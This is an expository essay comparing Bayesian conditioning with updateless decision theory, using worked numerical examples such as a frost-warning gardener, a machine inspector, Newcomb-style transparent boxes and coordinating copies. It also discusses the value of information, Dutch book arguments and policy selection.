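# Bayesian conditioning and updateless policy choice: what each revises, and which traps each falls into in repeated games

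## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In the standard Bayesian answer, the agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, then takes the action that does best on average under the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, skips the revision. An updateless agent keeps its initial probabilities, uses them to choose the best plan covering every possible observation, and takes the action that plan gives for what it has observed. The two procedures lead to the same action in many ordinary situations. They can lead to different actions when other parties predict what the agent would do, and they may also differ in how easily an agent gets stuck in a repeated game.

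That last possibility came up in a short exchange on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai published his theory. Chris_Leong (2018), in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, had asked what an agent gives up by adopting one of a family of theories that includes UDT. For any decision procedure, he pointed out, someone could set up a situation that punishes that very procedure, so a gain on one class of problems might come with a loss on another. (The family has the name "timeless", he explained in a comment, because its members calculate what an agent at the start of time would commit itself to doing in the present situation.)

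Gordon Seidoh Worley, who described himself as an outsider to the field, replied with a different doubt. He argued that real agents have limited computing power and information, and that we should expect them to change how they decide as they learn and think more. He had understood these theories to aim for an agent that avoids the traps that arise when agents revise how they decide based on the outcomes of iterated games. In an iterated, or repeated, game, the same players play round after round.

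Leong answered that earlier calculations can go out of date under any decision theory. A Bayesian agent updates its model of the world on the evidence, while in UDT the model stays the same "but the selected agents change", so he did not find it obvious that either is worse in this respect. He then corrected himself twice. He had written TDT (timeless decision theory, a related proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky) where he meant UDT, and he added that UDT keeps a set of possible worlds fixed rather than a model of a single one. Worley wrote elsewhere in the thread that his concern had rested on a confusion and had dissolved. Perhaps he dropped it too quickly, since Leong's reply is only a few sentences long and does not argue that the problem affects both kinds of agent equally.

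### Worlds, policies and expected utility

A gardener has a tray of seedlings outdoors. At dusk she hears a forecast, which may include a frost warning, and then decides whether to cover the seedlings for the night.

A possible world is one complete way things might be, including how anyone else involved would respond to her. Only two facts matter in this example, whether there is a warning and whether there is a frost, so four worlds are enough. Her prior is the probability she gives each world before she hears the forecast. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. Live seedlings count for 10 and dead ones for 0, and the trouble of covering them subtracts 2.

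| Possible world | Prior | Utility if she covers | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, frost | 0.20 | 8 | 0 |
| Warning, no frost | 0.10 | 8 | 10 |
| No warning, frost | 0.05 | 8 | 0 |
| No warning, no frost | 0.65 | 8 | 10 |

The forecast is her observation, and covering or not covering is her action. A policy assigns an action to every observation she might make. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski writes a policy as a function π from a set O of observations to a set A of actions, where π(o) must be an action available after observation o. He also stipulates that no action is available after two different observations, so "cover after a warning" and "cover after no warning" are separate actions. This makes it harder to confuse choosing an action with choosing a policy.

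With two observations and two actions, the gardener has four policies. She finds a policy's expected utility by multiplying the utility it yields in each world by that world's prior and adding the results. Covering only after a warning gives 0.20 × 8 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.65 × 10 = 8.9. Always covering gives 8, never covering gives 7.5, and covering only when there is no warning gives 6.6. An updateless agent makes this comparison and picks the policy worth 8.9. When it hears a warning, it covers the seedlings because the policy assigns that action to a warning.

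An updateful agent waits for the forecast before choosing. If it hears a warning, it drops the two worlds without a warning and rescales the probabilities of the other two from 0.20 and 0.10 to two thirds and one third. This is conditioning, and the new probabilities are the posterior. Under the posterior, covering the seedlings is worth 8 and leaving them open is worth about 3.3, so the updateful agent covers them too.

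"Observation" has a broad meaning in this literature. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent's input as a string that represents all its memories and sensory data. In a repeated game, the observation in round ten therefore includes whatever the agent remembers of the first nine. An updateless agent can behave differently in round ten because of what happened in round three, as long as its policy has an entry for that history. Worley partly recognized this, noting in a parenthesis that a timeless agent's way of deciding might take memory into account.

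Repeating the choice makes the number of policies enormous. If the gardener faces the same choice on ten nights and remembers every forecast, she could have any of 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different records of forecasts, so there are 2 to the power 2,046 policies. No real agent could compare them one by one. When Worley raised the limits of computation, Leong accepted the point and replied that the theory is an ideal that real agents would approximate.

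The LessWrong post *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) gives an example in which, unlike in the gardener's, choosing a whole policy changes the answer. Alice plays a version of chicken against a predictor, a party that works out what she would do and acts on the result. The predictor moves first and either swerves or dares. Alice sees the move and then makes her own, so her policy is a pair of actions, one for seeing the predictor swerve and one for seeing it dare. Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better to swerve. But if her policy is to dare even then, the predictor foresees this and swerves, which leads to the best outcome she can get. So what she would do on seeing it dare determines whether she ever sees it swerve and can collect the better payoff. This is an example of cross-branch dependence, in which what the agent does, or would do, in one branch affects what it stands to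 gain from another. A branch is the set of possible worlds in which the agent makes one particular observation. The gardener's example has no such dependence because her policy doesn't affect the weather.

Alice's preferences change along the way. Beforehand she would like to be someone who dares whatever happens, but after the predictor has dared she would rather swerve. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this sort of conflict, called dynamic inconsistency, as the problem that UDT addresses. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make when acting. The entry gives the example of an impatient person who values $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year runs out, the preference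 for waiting disappears. Discounting the future differently would fix this inconsistency, which lies in the person's values, but Alice's comes from what she has seen and remains even if her values never change.

The phrase "the probabilities it started with" leaves open when the start is. *Open-minded updatelessness* calls the moment whose beliefs the agent adopts when it decides to go updateless "time 0". For Alice that might be this morning. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth (2025) reports that he spent a week talking with people who work on the theory and found no agreement about how far back to go. He thinks the strongest and perhaps original view is that time 0 should be as early as possible, even before the agent existed, in case someone reasoned about its design when deciding whether to create it. A prior from that far back contains almost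 no knowledge of the actual world. The choice of time 0 therefore affects a good deal how much an updateless agent has at stake in the quality of its prior.

### Three meanings of "updating which agent one is"

Leong's remark that in UDT "the selected agents change" suggests that a Bayesian updates its beliefs about the world, while an updateless agent updates which agent it is. Worley read the remark in roughly this way and spoke of being able to "become a different agent". This interpretation can mean at least three things.

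"Updating" may mean choosing among policies. Each policy describes a possible agent, such as the gardener who covers only after warnings or the Alice who always dares, and choosing a policy means choosing which of these agents to be. This is the central operation in UDT, but "updating" is an odd word for it because it doesn't use what the agent has observed. For example, the forecast does not change the figure of 8.9.

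It may also mean using an observation to find out which of one's possible situations this is. The gardener's policy has two entries, and the gardener uses the warning to select which one to carry out. In Dai's version the agent is a program, and the possible worlds are larger programs that may run it. The agent can ignore a world that never runs it on the input it has received, provided that what happens there is also logically independent of its output. It doesn't need to set that world's probability to zero and rescale the rest. The proviso is important because the agent must still consider worlds where a predictor's move depends on what the agent would do on this input, even if the agent never receives the input there. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a commentary on an essay about decision theory, makes a related point about the word "you". If the same algorithm runs in many places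 in the universe, there is no further fact about which of the copies is really oneself. An observation can then only narrow down which copies are receiving this input.

The phrase may also mean replacing an already chosen policy after further thought. The gardener may come to think that her prior for frost was careless, and draw up a new policy from a better prior. Plain UDT as defined above does not allow this, since the agent chooses once, by its original prior. Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that it should. He says that people who adopt the theory are still working out which prior they endorse, and ought to be able to revise it as they learn more about which one is right. His proposal amends UDT, and the case for it is different from the case for choosing policies in the first place.

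Once these meanings are separated, Leong and Worley seem to have been discussing different things. Worley was worried about agents that revise how they decide, which means replacing one policy with another. Leong was describing what new information does in UDT. His phrase best fits the sense of finding one's situation, in which the possible worlds do not change and the input selects the instances of the agent whose choice is now at issue. This reading is a guess, because he did not spell it out. If it is right, his answer did not address Worley's question about revision.

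### What stays fixed and what changes

The contrast between a Bayesian who revises a model and an updateless agent who keeps one is also somewhat inaccurate about the Bayesian, who in the standard treatment has a fixed set of hypotheses too. When the gardener conditions on the warning, she keeps the same four worlds and assigns two of them probability zero.

| | Updateful agent | Updateless agent |
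|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The set of possible worlds; the utilities | The set of possible worlds; the utilities; the prior weights; the policy, once chosen |
| What changes | The weights on the worlds, and with them the ranking of actions | Which entry of the policy applies |
| What an observation does | Removes the worlds it excludes and rescales the rest | Picks out the entry to carry out |

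Leong corrected his description from a model of one world to a set of possible worlds, which makes the difference between the two agents smaller than his first wording suggested. The set is fixed for both agents, and only the updateful one changes the weights. As defined here, neither agent can come to consider a possibility that was missing from its set at the start.

Bayesians disagree about whether changing the weights is a rational requirement in its own right. Wolfgang Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic rationality*, favours a picture in which a rational agent updates an internal representation of the world as sensory stimulation arrives. He finds that most philosophers reject norms that tie present beliefs to past ones, and hold that beliefs should fit the evidence one has now. This disagreement makes little difference to the comparison with UDT, because on both views the agent acts on probabilities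 that take its present evidence into account, and an updateless agent does not.

### What counts as a trap

In this report, a trap is a state, belief or commitment after which an agent following its own rule cannot reach, or never discovers, a better payoff that was once available. In reinforcement learning theory, where agents learn by trial and error, "trap" usually refers more narrowly to actions that do irreversible long-term damage. For example, a gardener who grows each year's crop from the previous year's seed is in this narrower kind of trap after losing every plant in one frost.

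An agent's beliefs can trap it even when no damage has been done. If the gardener is convinced that a certain variety cannot grow in her soil, she never plants it and never sees the evidence that would correct her. As Wyeth writes, an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never learn that it was wrong. A commitment can have the same effect even when the agent does see the evidence. If the gardener decided long ago to cover the seedlings every night, for reasons that were good by her beliefs at the time, and her rule does not allow her to reconsider, she will keep covering them even after ten mild winters.

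An agent can end up in a trap without having chosen badly. Under the gardener's best policy there is a 0.05 chance of a frost without a warning, and if those were her only seedlings she cannot recover, though no other policy was better by her prior. Demski observes that if the world might contain deadly traps, exploring it in order to learn is not rational, and that the study of learning may therefore have to assume that there are none. An updateless agent may also make a commitment that brings a severe loss in the branch it is in, for the sake of a larger gain in another branch. This looks like a trap when judged by the actual branch alone, but may be worthwhile when all the branches are weighted by the prior.

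The question is whether updateful and updateless agents are equally prone to traps in repeated games. In his reply, Leong claimed only that calculations go out of date for both. An outdated calculation is harmless if the agent can redo it in time, but the gardener without seed is stuck even if her calculations are current. Any answer must also specify which games the agents play, since by the argument in Leong's post, someone can always construct a game that ruins a given procedure.

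## How conditioning changes beliefs and choices

The gardener's table already gave a probability for every combination of warning and frost, so she could condition on the warning just by crossing out worlds and rescaling. Agents often have only a few rival hypotheses, a prior for each, and some idea of how probable each possible observation is under each hypothesis. The probability of an observation given a hypothesis is called the likelihood.

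Suppose an inspector has to guess whether a machine is sound or faulty, and gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. A right guess pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Her utility is measured in dollars. Before guessing, she can run a test whose result is "pass" with probability 0.8 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty, and "fail" otherwise. The machine's state and the test result together define four possible worlds, and she finds the probability of each by multiplying the prior by the likelihood.

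| Possible world | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, pass | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Sound, fail | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty, pass | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty, fail | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |

The test result is "pass". She conditions as the gardener did, in the two steps that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. She sets the probability of the "fail" worlds to zero, then divides 0.40 and 0.10 by their sum to get a posterior of 0.8 for sound and 0.2 for faulty. The sound "pass" world is still four times as probable as the faulty one, as it was before the test. This seems right, since "pass" is true in both worlds and by itself is no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

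Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, found by adding up prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. Here that is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.

After a "pass", guessing "sound" is worth an expected $80 and guessing "faulty" $20, so she guesses "sound". After a "fail", the figures swap, and she guesses "faulty" for an expected $80. Without the test, either guess would be worth an expected $50, so she should be willing to pay up to $30 for the test.

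A second test with independent errors leaves her expected winnings at $80. If it agrees with the first, she makes the guess she would have made anyway. If it disagrees, her probability returns to 0.5 and either guess is equally good. A third test would raise her expected winnings to $89.60, because she could then go with the majority.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The second test was useless to the inspector but did her no harm. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an agent that maximizes expected utility and conditions on what it learns never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before it acts. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that stayed unpublished for decades, Ramsey (1990) had already proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931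 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner of Good's argument.

The proof is short. The possible observations divide the worlds into branches. Let a be any action the agent might settle on without looking, and let a(E) be the action it would choose in branch E after conditioning. Since a(E) is the best action by the posterior in that branch, it does at least as well there as a does. Multiplying both sides by P(E) turns the posterior weights back into prior weights, which gives

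Σ P(w) × U(a(E), w) ≥ Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

with both sums running over the worlds w in E. Adding these inequalities across all the branches gives the value of looking first on the left and the value of a on the right. Because a could be any action, looking first is at least as good as the best uninformed choice. It is strictly better unless some single action is best in every branch that has positive probability. In the inspector's case, always guessing "sound" collects $40 from the "pass" branch and $10 from the "fail" branch. Switching to "faulty" after a "fail" turns the $10 into $40.

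Good's theorem assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it observes, but a gambler who glances at a cloudy sky may only become more confident that the racecourse will be muddy. Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule for this kind of learning, and Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, shows that Good's result still holds under this rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows, however, that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing rules for how such agents should decide. It can also fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, which sometimes do better by their own standards if they refuse free evidence.

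### Two arguments for conditioning itself

Good assumes that the agent conditions. One argument for conditioning, the diachronic Dutch book argument, is that a bookmaker could take money from an agent that planned to do anything else. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss, and a diachronic one spreads the bets over time. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout and that Paul Teller then published it with his permission.

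Suppose the inspector plans to set her probability that the machine is sound at only 0.7 after a pass, instead of 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets before the test. The first costs $80. It pays $100 if the machine passes and is sound, pays nothing if it passes but is faulty, and refunds the $80 if it fails. The second costs $5 and pays $10 if the machine passes. Both prices are fair by her prior. If the machine passes, the first ticket is now worth only $70 to her, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price.

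| | Test reads "pass" | Test reads "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | −$80 + $70 = −$10 | −$80 + $80 = $0 |
| Second ticket | −$5 + $10 = +$5 | −$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She loses $5 whatever happens. If she had planned to move to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would have bought the first ticket from her for $80 and, after a "pass", sold it back to her for $90. The bookmaker would have sold her the second ticket as before, and she would again have lost $5 either way. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar case in which three wagers guarantee a loss of two cents.

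The argument depends on the bookmaker knowing her rule in advance, since otherwise he cannot tell which side of the bets to take. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the scheme does not work against someone who waits for the evidence and then chooses new probabilities in some unannounced way. The argument also measures belief by betting prices, which works badly for a person who hates to gamble. Even if it succeeds, it may show only that failing to condition loses money, and some philosophers want to know what is wrong with it as a way of forming beliefs.

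Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, try to meet that demand. They score an agent's probabilities by how accurately they represent the actual world, and prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating rule that maximizes the expected score. One such score subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between a hypothesis's probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The inspector can use the prior weights within the "pass" branch to calculate the expected penalty for different probabilities of "sound". The expected penalty is 0.16 for a probability of 0.8, 0.17 for 0.7 and 0.20 for 1, so 0.8 does best.

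This result depends on the score. If the penalty were the distance instead of its square, certainty would have an expected penalty of 0.20 and a probability of 0.8 would have one of 0.32, so the inspector would do best to be certain. Greaves and Wallace need a strictly proper score, meaning one under which an agent with any set of probabilities expects to do better by keeping them than by adopting any others. With such a score, their proof has the same structure as Good's, except that the agent adopts a probability instead of taking an action. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out an earlier version by Peter Brown, in which the agent chooses among updating rules by their expected utility. The inspector's second test also has some value under the accuracy approach, because it lowers her expected penalty from 0.16 to about 0.12, even though it cannot raise her winnings.

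Greaves and Wallace also assume that the agent knows beforehand which propositions it might learn, that exactly one of them is true, and that it will learn that one. Suppose the inspector's assistant runs the test twice and tells her about a pass if there was one, choosing at random which to report if there were two. He tells her that the first test passed. Conditioning on "the first test passed" gives a probability of 0.8 that the machine is sound. But when both tests pass, he sometimes reports the second instead, so the propositions she might learn can both be true. Conditioning on the fact that he told her about the first test gives only about 0.73. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Miriam Schoenfield has shown that, in general, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to condition on having received the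 evidence.

The major arguments for conditioning assess a plan for responding to evidence from the standpoint of the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they support planning to condition but leave open whether the agent should carry out the plan once the evidence is in. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew have argued that the agent should carry it out. In their argument, an agent that has learned something uses its prior to choose new probabilities but counts only the worlds where the evidence is true. An updateless agent refuses to limit itself to those worlds when it chooses actions, so it could accept that planning to condition gives the most accurate beliefs and still not act on those beliefs.

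### Where beliefs end up

If the inspector can keep testing, her beliefs should settle on the truth. Each "pass" multiplies the odds of sound against faulty by four, and each "fail" divides them by four. A sound machine passes about eight times in ten, so ten typical readings, with eight passes and two fails, multiply the odds by 4 to the power 6, or 4,096. If she started at even odds, her probability that the machine is sound rises to about 0.9998. A colleague who started at only 0.01 would reach about 0.98 after the same readings. Enough independent readings will overcome the colleague's low prior for the truth, as long as it is above zero.

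Mathematicians have proved much more general results, called merging-of-opinions theorems. Under suitable conditions, two agents who share ever more evidence must each be certain that their probabilities will converge. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2022) describes the standard results as covering "sufficiently similar priors", and extends them to sets of probabilities that agents update by Jeffrey's rule. Critics reply that the agents' certainty doesn't guarantee convergence, and that convergence may take too long to be useful. Repeated games add another difficulty. The inspector's readings arrive whatever she guesses, but a player's moves often determine what the player sees, and some priors lead to moves that cut off the evidence needed to correct them.

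Before the first test, the inspector knows that her probability for "sound" will move to either 0.8 or 0.2. She considers the two equally likely, so they average to 0.5, her current probability. This illustrates the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It holds that one's current probability for a claim, given that one's later probability for it will be x, should be x. If she were sure that the test would raise her confidence whatever the result, she should already be more confident. One defense of the principle derives it from the agent's certainty that it will condition.

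A person should not always defer to the probabilities she expects to have later. Someone eating spaghetti tonight can foresee that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give a low probability to having eaten spaghetti, though she has no reason to doubt it now. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memory of the trip on arrival with one of the mountains. If the coin sends her by the mountains, she is certain of her route on the way, but she knows that her probability for it will fall to 0.5 when she arrives, because she would have the same memories either way. She should not adopt that later probability now, even though her memory works perfectly throughout.

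### What conditioning cannot do

A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, because rescaling only multiplies probabilities. Suppose the inspector has ruled out that the test's gauge is stuck on "pass". After fifty passes she will be all but certain that the machine is sound. If she had given a stuck gauge a probability of only 0.001 and split the rest evenly, those fifty passes would have raised that probability to about 0.99. Her probability that the machine is sound would then be close to 0.5, because a stuck gauge's readings don't depend on the machine's condition.

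Regularity, the requirement that every consistent hypothesis get some positive probability, is an obvious precaution but hard to maintain. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, gives zero to the exact value 0.5, yet its beliefs seem reasonable. Conditioning itself also violates regularity, because it sets the probability of everything incompatible with the evidence to zero. If the evidence was mistaken, no later conditioning can raise those probabilities again.

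The problem is worse if the inspector never thought of the stuck gauge, because she then has neither a probability for it nor the likelihoods needed to revise one. One proposal keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses and adds the new one, so that 1 : 2 becomes 1 : 2 : x, but the old probabilities don't determine x. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers the Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents who are aware of all their options and all the relevant possibilities and can judge them precisely, but he thinks these conditions do not hold in many circumstances.

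Conditioning also has trouble accounting for beliefs that change through thought alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, but he had made no new observation to condition on. The usual reply is that he learned a logical fact, that the theory has this consequence. Learning it could raise his confidence only if he had been uncertain of it before, but the standard probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of one. Uncertainty about something that computation alone would settle is called logical uncertainty.

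### When looking changes the payoff

In Good's proof, the prior weights P(w) and the utilities U(a, w) are the same whether or not the agent looks. The test may change the inspector's beliefs about the machine, but not the machine, the prize or how anyone treats her. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, then turns to what the proof presupposes. Wheeler describes the standard reply that in any apparent exception, the information has a hidden cost. If whoever pays the prize cuts it to $60 for anyone who has seen the test, the inspector's expected winnings fall to $48, which is less than the $50 she would expect from guessing blind. On the standard reply, the information was worth $30 to her but had a hidden cost of $32.

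That accounting works when the cost comes from looking itself. It is less helpful when the payer is a predictor who sets the prize after a "fail" according to what the agent would guess after a "pass". Good's proof picks the best action in each branch separately and then adds up the results, which is valid only if changing the action in one branch doesn't affect the payoffs in the others. If it does, the best actions for the individual branches may not give the best total.

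## How an updateless agent chooses a policy

If a choice in one branch can change the payoff in another, an agent needs a way to work out everything its choice affects. *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts from that problem. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S, receives its memories and sensory data as a string X, and must return an output string Y. The answer "run S" doesn't help the algorithm choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

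Dai then asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of another output Z. The first consequences are mathematical. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can work out how this changes its later steps. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a second program that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. A predictor can be tied to the agent in this way without running the agent's code.

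To include physical events, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program that is, so its designers give it a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, which represent the possible worlds. They also give it a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of execution histories, one for each program on the list. An execution history is a record of how a program runs.

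When the algorithm receives X, it takes each output it might return and estimates how probable every combination of histories would be if it returned that output. It uses these probabilities to calculate each output's expected utility, then returns the output with the highest.

The estimates come from a subroutine that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", but he doesn't explain how to build one. He regards reasoning under mathematical uncertainty and faithfully translating human preferences into preferences about programs as open problems. Even maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty is a placeholder. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister's short formal restatement, represents the missing subroutine as a function M that takes an input, an output and a combination of histories, and returns a probability. M doesn't need the worlds' full source code, only enough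 information about them to produce these probabilities.

### What the input does

The agent uses the input X to identify the worlds its choice affects, and it can ignore the others without conditioning on X. For example, when the gardener hears a warning, she has to decide only what to do after a warning. In the two worlds with a warning, covering the seedlings contributes 0.20 × 8 + 0.10 × 8 = 2.4 to her expected utility, and leaving them open contributes 0.10 × 10 = 1. The two worlds without a warning contribute 6.5 if her policy leaves the seedlings open there and 5.6 if it covers them. Either way, she adds the same amount to the totals for covering and for leaving open after a warning, so it can't change which total is larger.

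This cancellation also requires her utility to be a sum over worlds. Dai's general utility function allows preferences about combinations of outcomes across worlds. An agent might want seedlings to survive in at least one world and not care in how many. If the seedlings are sure to survive in the worlds without a warning, covering them after a warning gains nothing. This agent can still ignore the other worlds when it works out the consequences of its choice, as Dai says, but it has to consider them when it ranks those consequences.

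### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai amended the algorithm. He had assumed that an agent would arrive at the best overall strategy by choosing the best output for each input as it came, but then he found an apparent counterexample. He explains this in a passage that he quotes in a comment on *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory.

A single world runs the agent twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2. Each copy must return A or B, and the copies cannot communicate. Each copy gets $10 if the two outputs differ and nothing if they match. The agent wants to maximize the total.

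To judge whether A is a good output, the copy with input 1 has to estimate what the other copy would do. The other copy runs the same code on an input that differs only in its label. A and B both seem to lead to nothing if the first copy expects the other to match its choice, and to $20 if it expects the other to do the opposite. Either way the options tie, so it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The copy with input 2 reasons in the same way and applies the same rule, so both return A and get nothing.

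The amended algorithm, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares whole maps from inputs to outputs.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie at $20, but both copies compare the same four maps and use the same tie-breaking rule, so they choose the same one, which gives A for input 1 and B for input 2. Each copy then gives the output that map assigns to its own input.

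A suitable mathematical intuition, M, can rescue the original algorithm. If M assigns probability 1 from the start to copy 1 returning A and copy 2 returning B, each copy calculates that its own predicted output is best, and the prediction comes true. But then whoever chose M has done the coordinating, and they could have used the same method to make the agent do almost anything. Dai's example shows that choosing the best output for each input doesn't guarantee the best map from inputs to outputs. It doesn't prove that every version of the original algorithm fails, because Dai leaves the source of M open.

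*UDT1.01* uses game theory to describe the versions of an agent in different situations as players who all want the same thing. These players can still get stuck in an equilibrium, where no player can improve the result by changing alone, even though a better arrangement exists. Suppose two copies each press one of two buttons. Each copy gets $100 if both press the first button, $200 if both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. If each expects the other to press the first button, each does best to press it too. Changing one entry of the map at a time never gets them to the $200, because they get nothing when only one copy switches, but an agent that compares whole maps finds the better option immediately.

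### The best map, and how many there are

McAllister writes f for a map from inputs to outputs, which is a policy, and M(f, E) for the probability that the worlds would run as in the combination of histories E if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every combination E. The algorithm finds the map f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The search for f* makes no use of X. As long as the agent remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

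The number of maps is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. Two actions and two observations give 4 maps, as in the table above, and two actions and four observations give 16. The gardener's ten nights had 2,046 possible records, so there were 2 to the power 2,046 maps. *UDT1.01* describes this growth as double-exponential in the number of rounds, since the exponent grows exponentially.

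In general, an updateless agent has to consider every policy, because an environment could reward exactly one and punish all the others. Before the game begins, the agent also needs the probabilities of the next observation for every policy and every possible history. *UDT1.01* objects that the theory includes this enormous amount of data in the problem statement without saying where it came from, although a learner would have to collect it along the way. Compared with an updateful agent, an updateless agent seems to escape the hazards of learning in a repeated game partly because the problem statement assumes that it already has the information it would otherwise have to learn.

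### Why choosing a policy is not enough

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) argues that an agent can choose a whole policy and still act like an updateful one, so choosing policies is not enough to separate UDT from the Bayesian procedure. One of its examples is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an agent faces two transparent boxes and can take either both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor that is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent, on seeing the second box full, would take only that box. Otherwise the second box is empty.

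Suppose the agent sees that the second box is full, conditions on this, and only then compares policies. It no longer considers worlds in which the box is empty. In the remaining worlds, taking only the full box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so it chooses a policy of taking both, just as it would if it were choosing a single action.

An agent that compares policies using its prior still counts the worlds where the second box is empty. It can expect $990,010 if its policy is to take only the second box when it is full and the $1,000 when it is empty. If its policy is to take both boxes whatever it sees, it can expect only $11,000, because the predictor will usually have left the second box empty.

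MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent must choose a policy instead of an action, and stop conditioning on what it observes, if it is to act as it would have committed to beforehand. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". They add that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions first would choose differently if it selected a policy instead of an action.

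Dai's two copies seem to provide one, although that paper's models contain only a single decision and so don't cover them. Conditioning on being copy 1 excludes no possible world, because the same world contains both copies, so comparing whole maps is enough to solve the problem. With the transparent boxes, Dai's original algorithm takes only the full box even though it chooses one output at a time, because it doesn't condition and it counts the effect of its output for "full" on the prediction. Giving up conditioning and comparing whole maps therefore correct different failures.

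The boxes also show why it helps to make predictions depend on policies. If the predictor forecast what the agent would actually do, an agent could take both boxes when the second was full and only the second when it was empty. Every forecast would then be wrong, contradicting the assumption that the predictor is reliable. Forecasting only what the policy prescribes for a full box avoids this contradiction.

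An agent that makes both changes still needs an account of how outcomes depend on its policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an updateless agent plays against a twin with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues find that the agent defects if it counts only the physical effects of its policy, because its policy does not physically alter the twin's. If it counts logical consequences, as Dai's algorithm does, it cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn these logical consequences from observation and experiment. Dai's unexplained mathematical intuition would have to supply them.

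### Choosing without knowing which copy one is

When several copies of an agent have the same memories, each can ask which one it is. Philosophers call beliefs about this self-locating. One approach is to assign a probability to being each copy and then maximize expected utility as usual.

In a mailing list post, *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) argued against the view that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's brain into a computer. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and promises to support the prisoner's family if the prisoner wins a guessing game about the result.

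In one version, the prisoner has to guess whether the die landed on 0. If it did, the scientist runs 81 identical copies of the prisoner; otherwise, he runs only one. A 0 therefore contributes 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 expected copies, and the other outcomes contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A prisoner who reasons like a random sample from these copies gives a 0 a probability of 8.1 / 9 = 0.9 and, acting on that figure alone, guesses 0. But all the copies receive the same input and make the same guess, so the family gets support only one time in ten.

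An updateless prisoner compares the policy "guess 0", which wins with probability 0.1, with "guess another number", which wins with probability 0.9, and chooses the second. It doesn't need a probability for being one copy and not another, because it is choosing for every copy that receives this input. If the scientist paid separately for each copy that guessed correctly, the expected number of payments would be 8.1 for guessing 0 and 0.9 for guessing another number, so the prisoner would guess 0.

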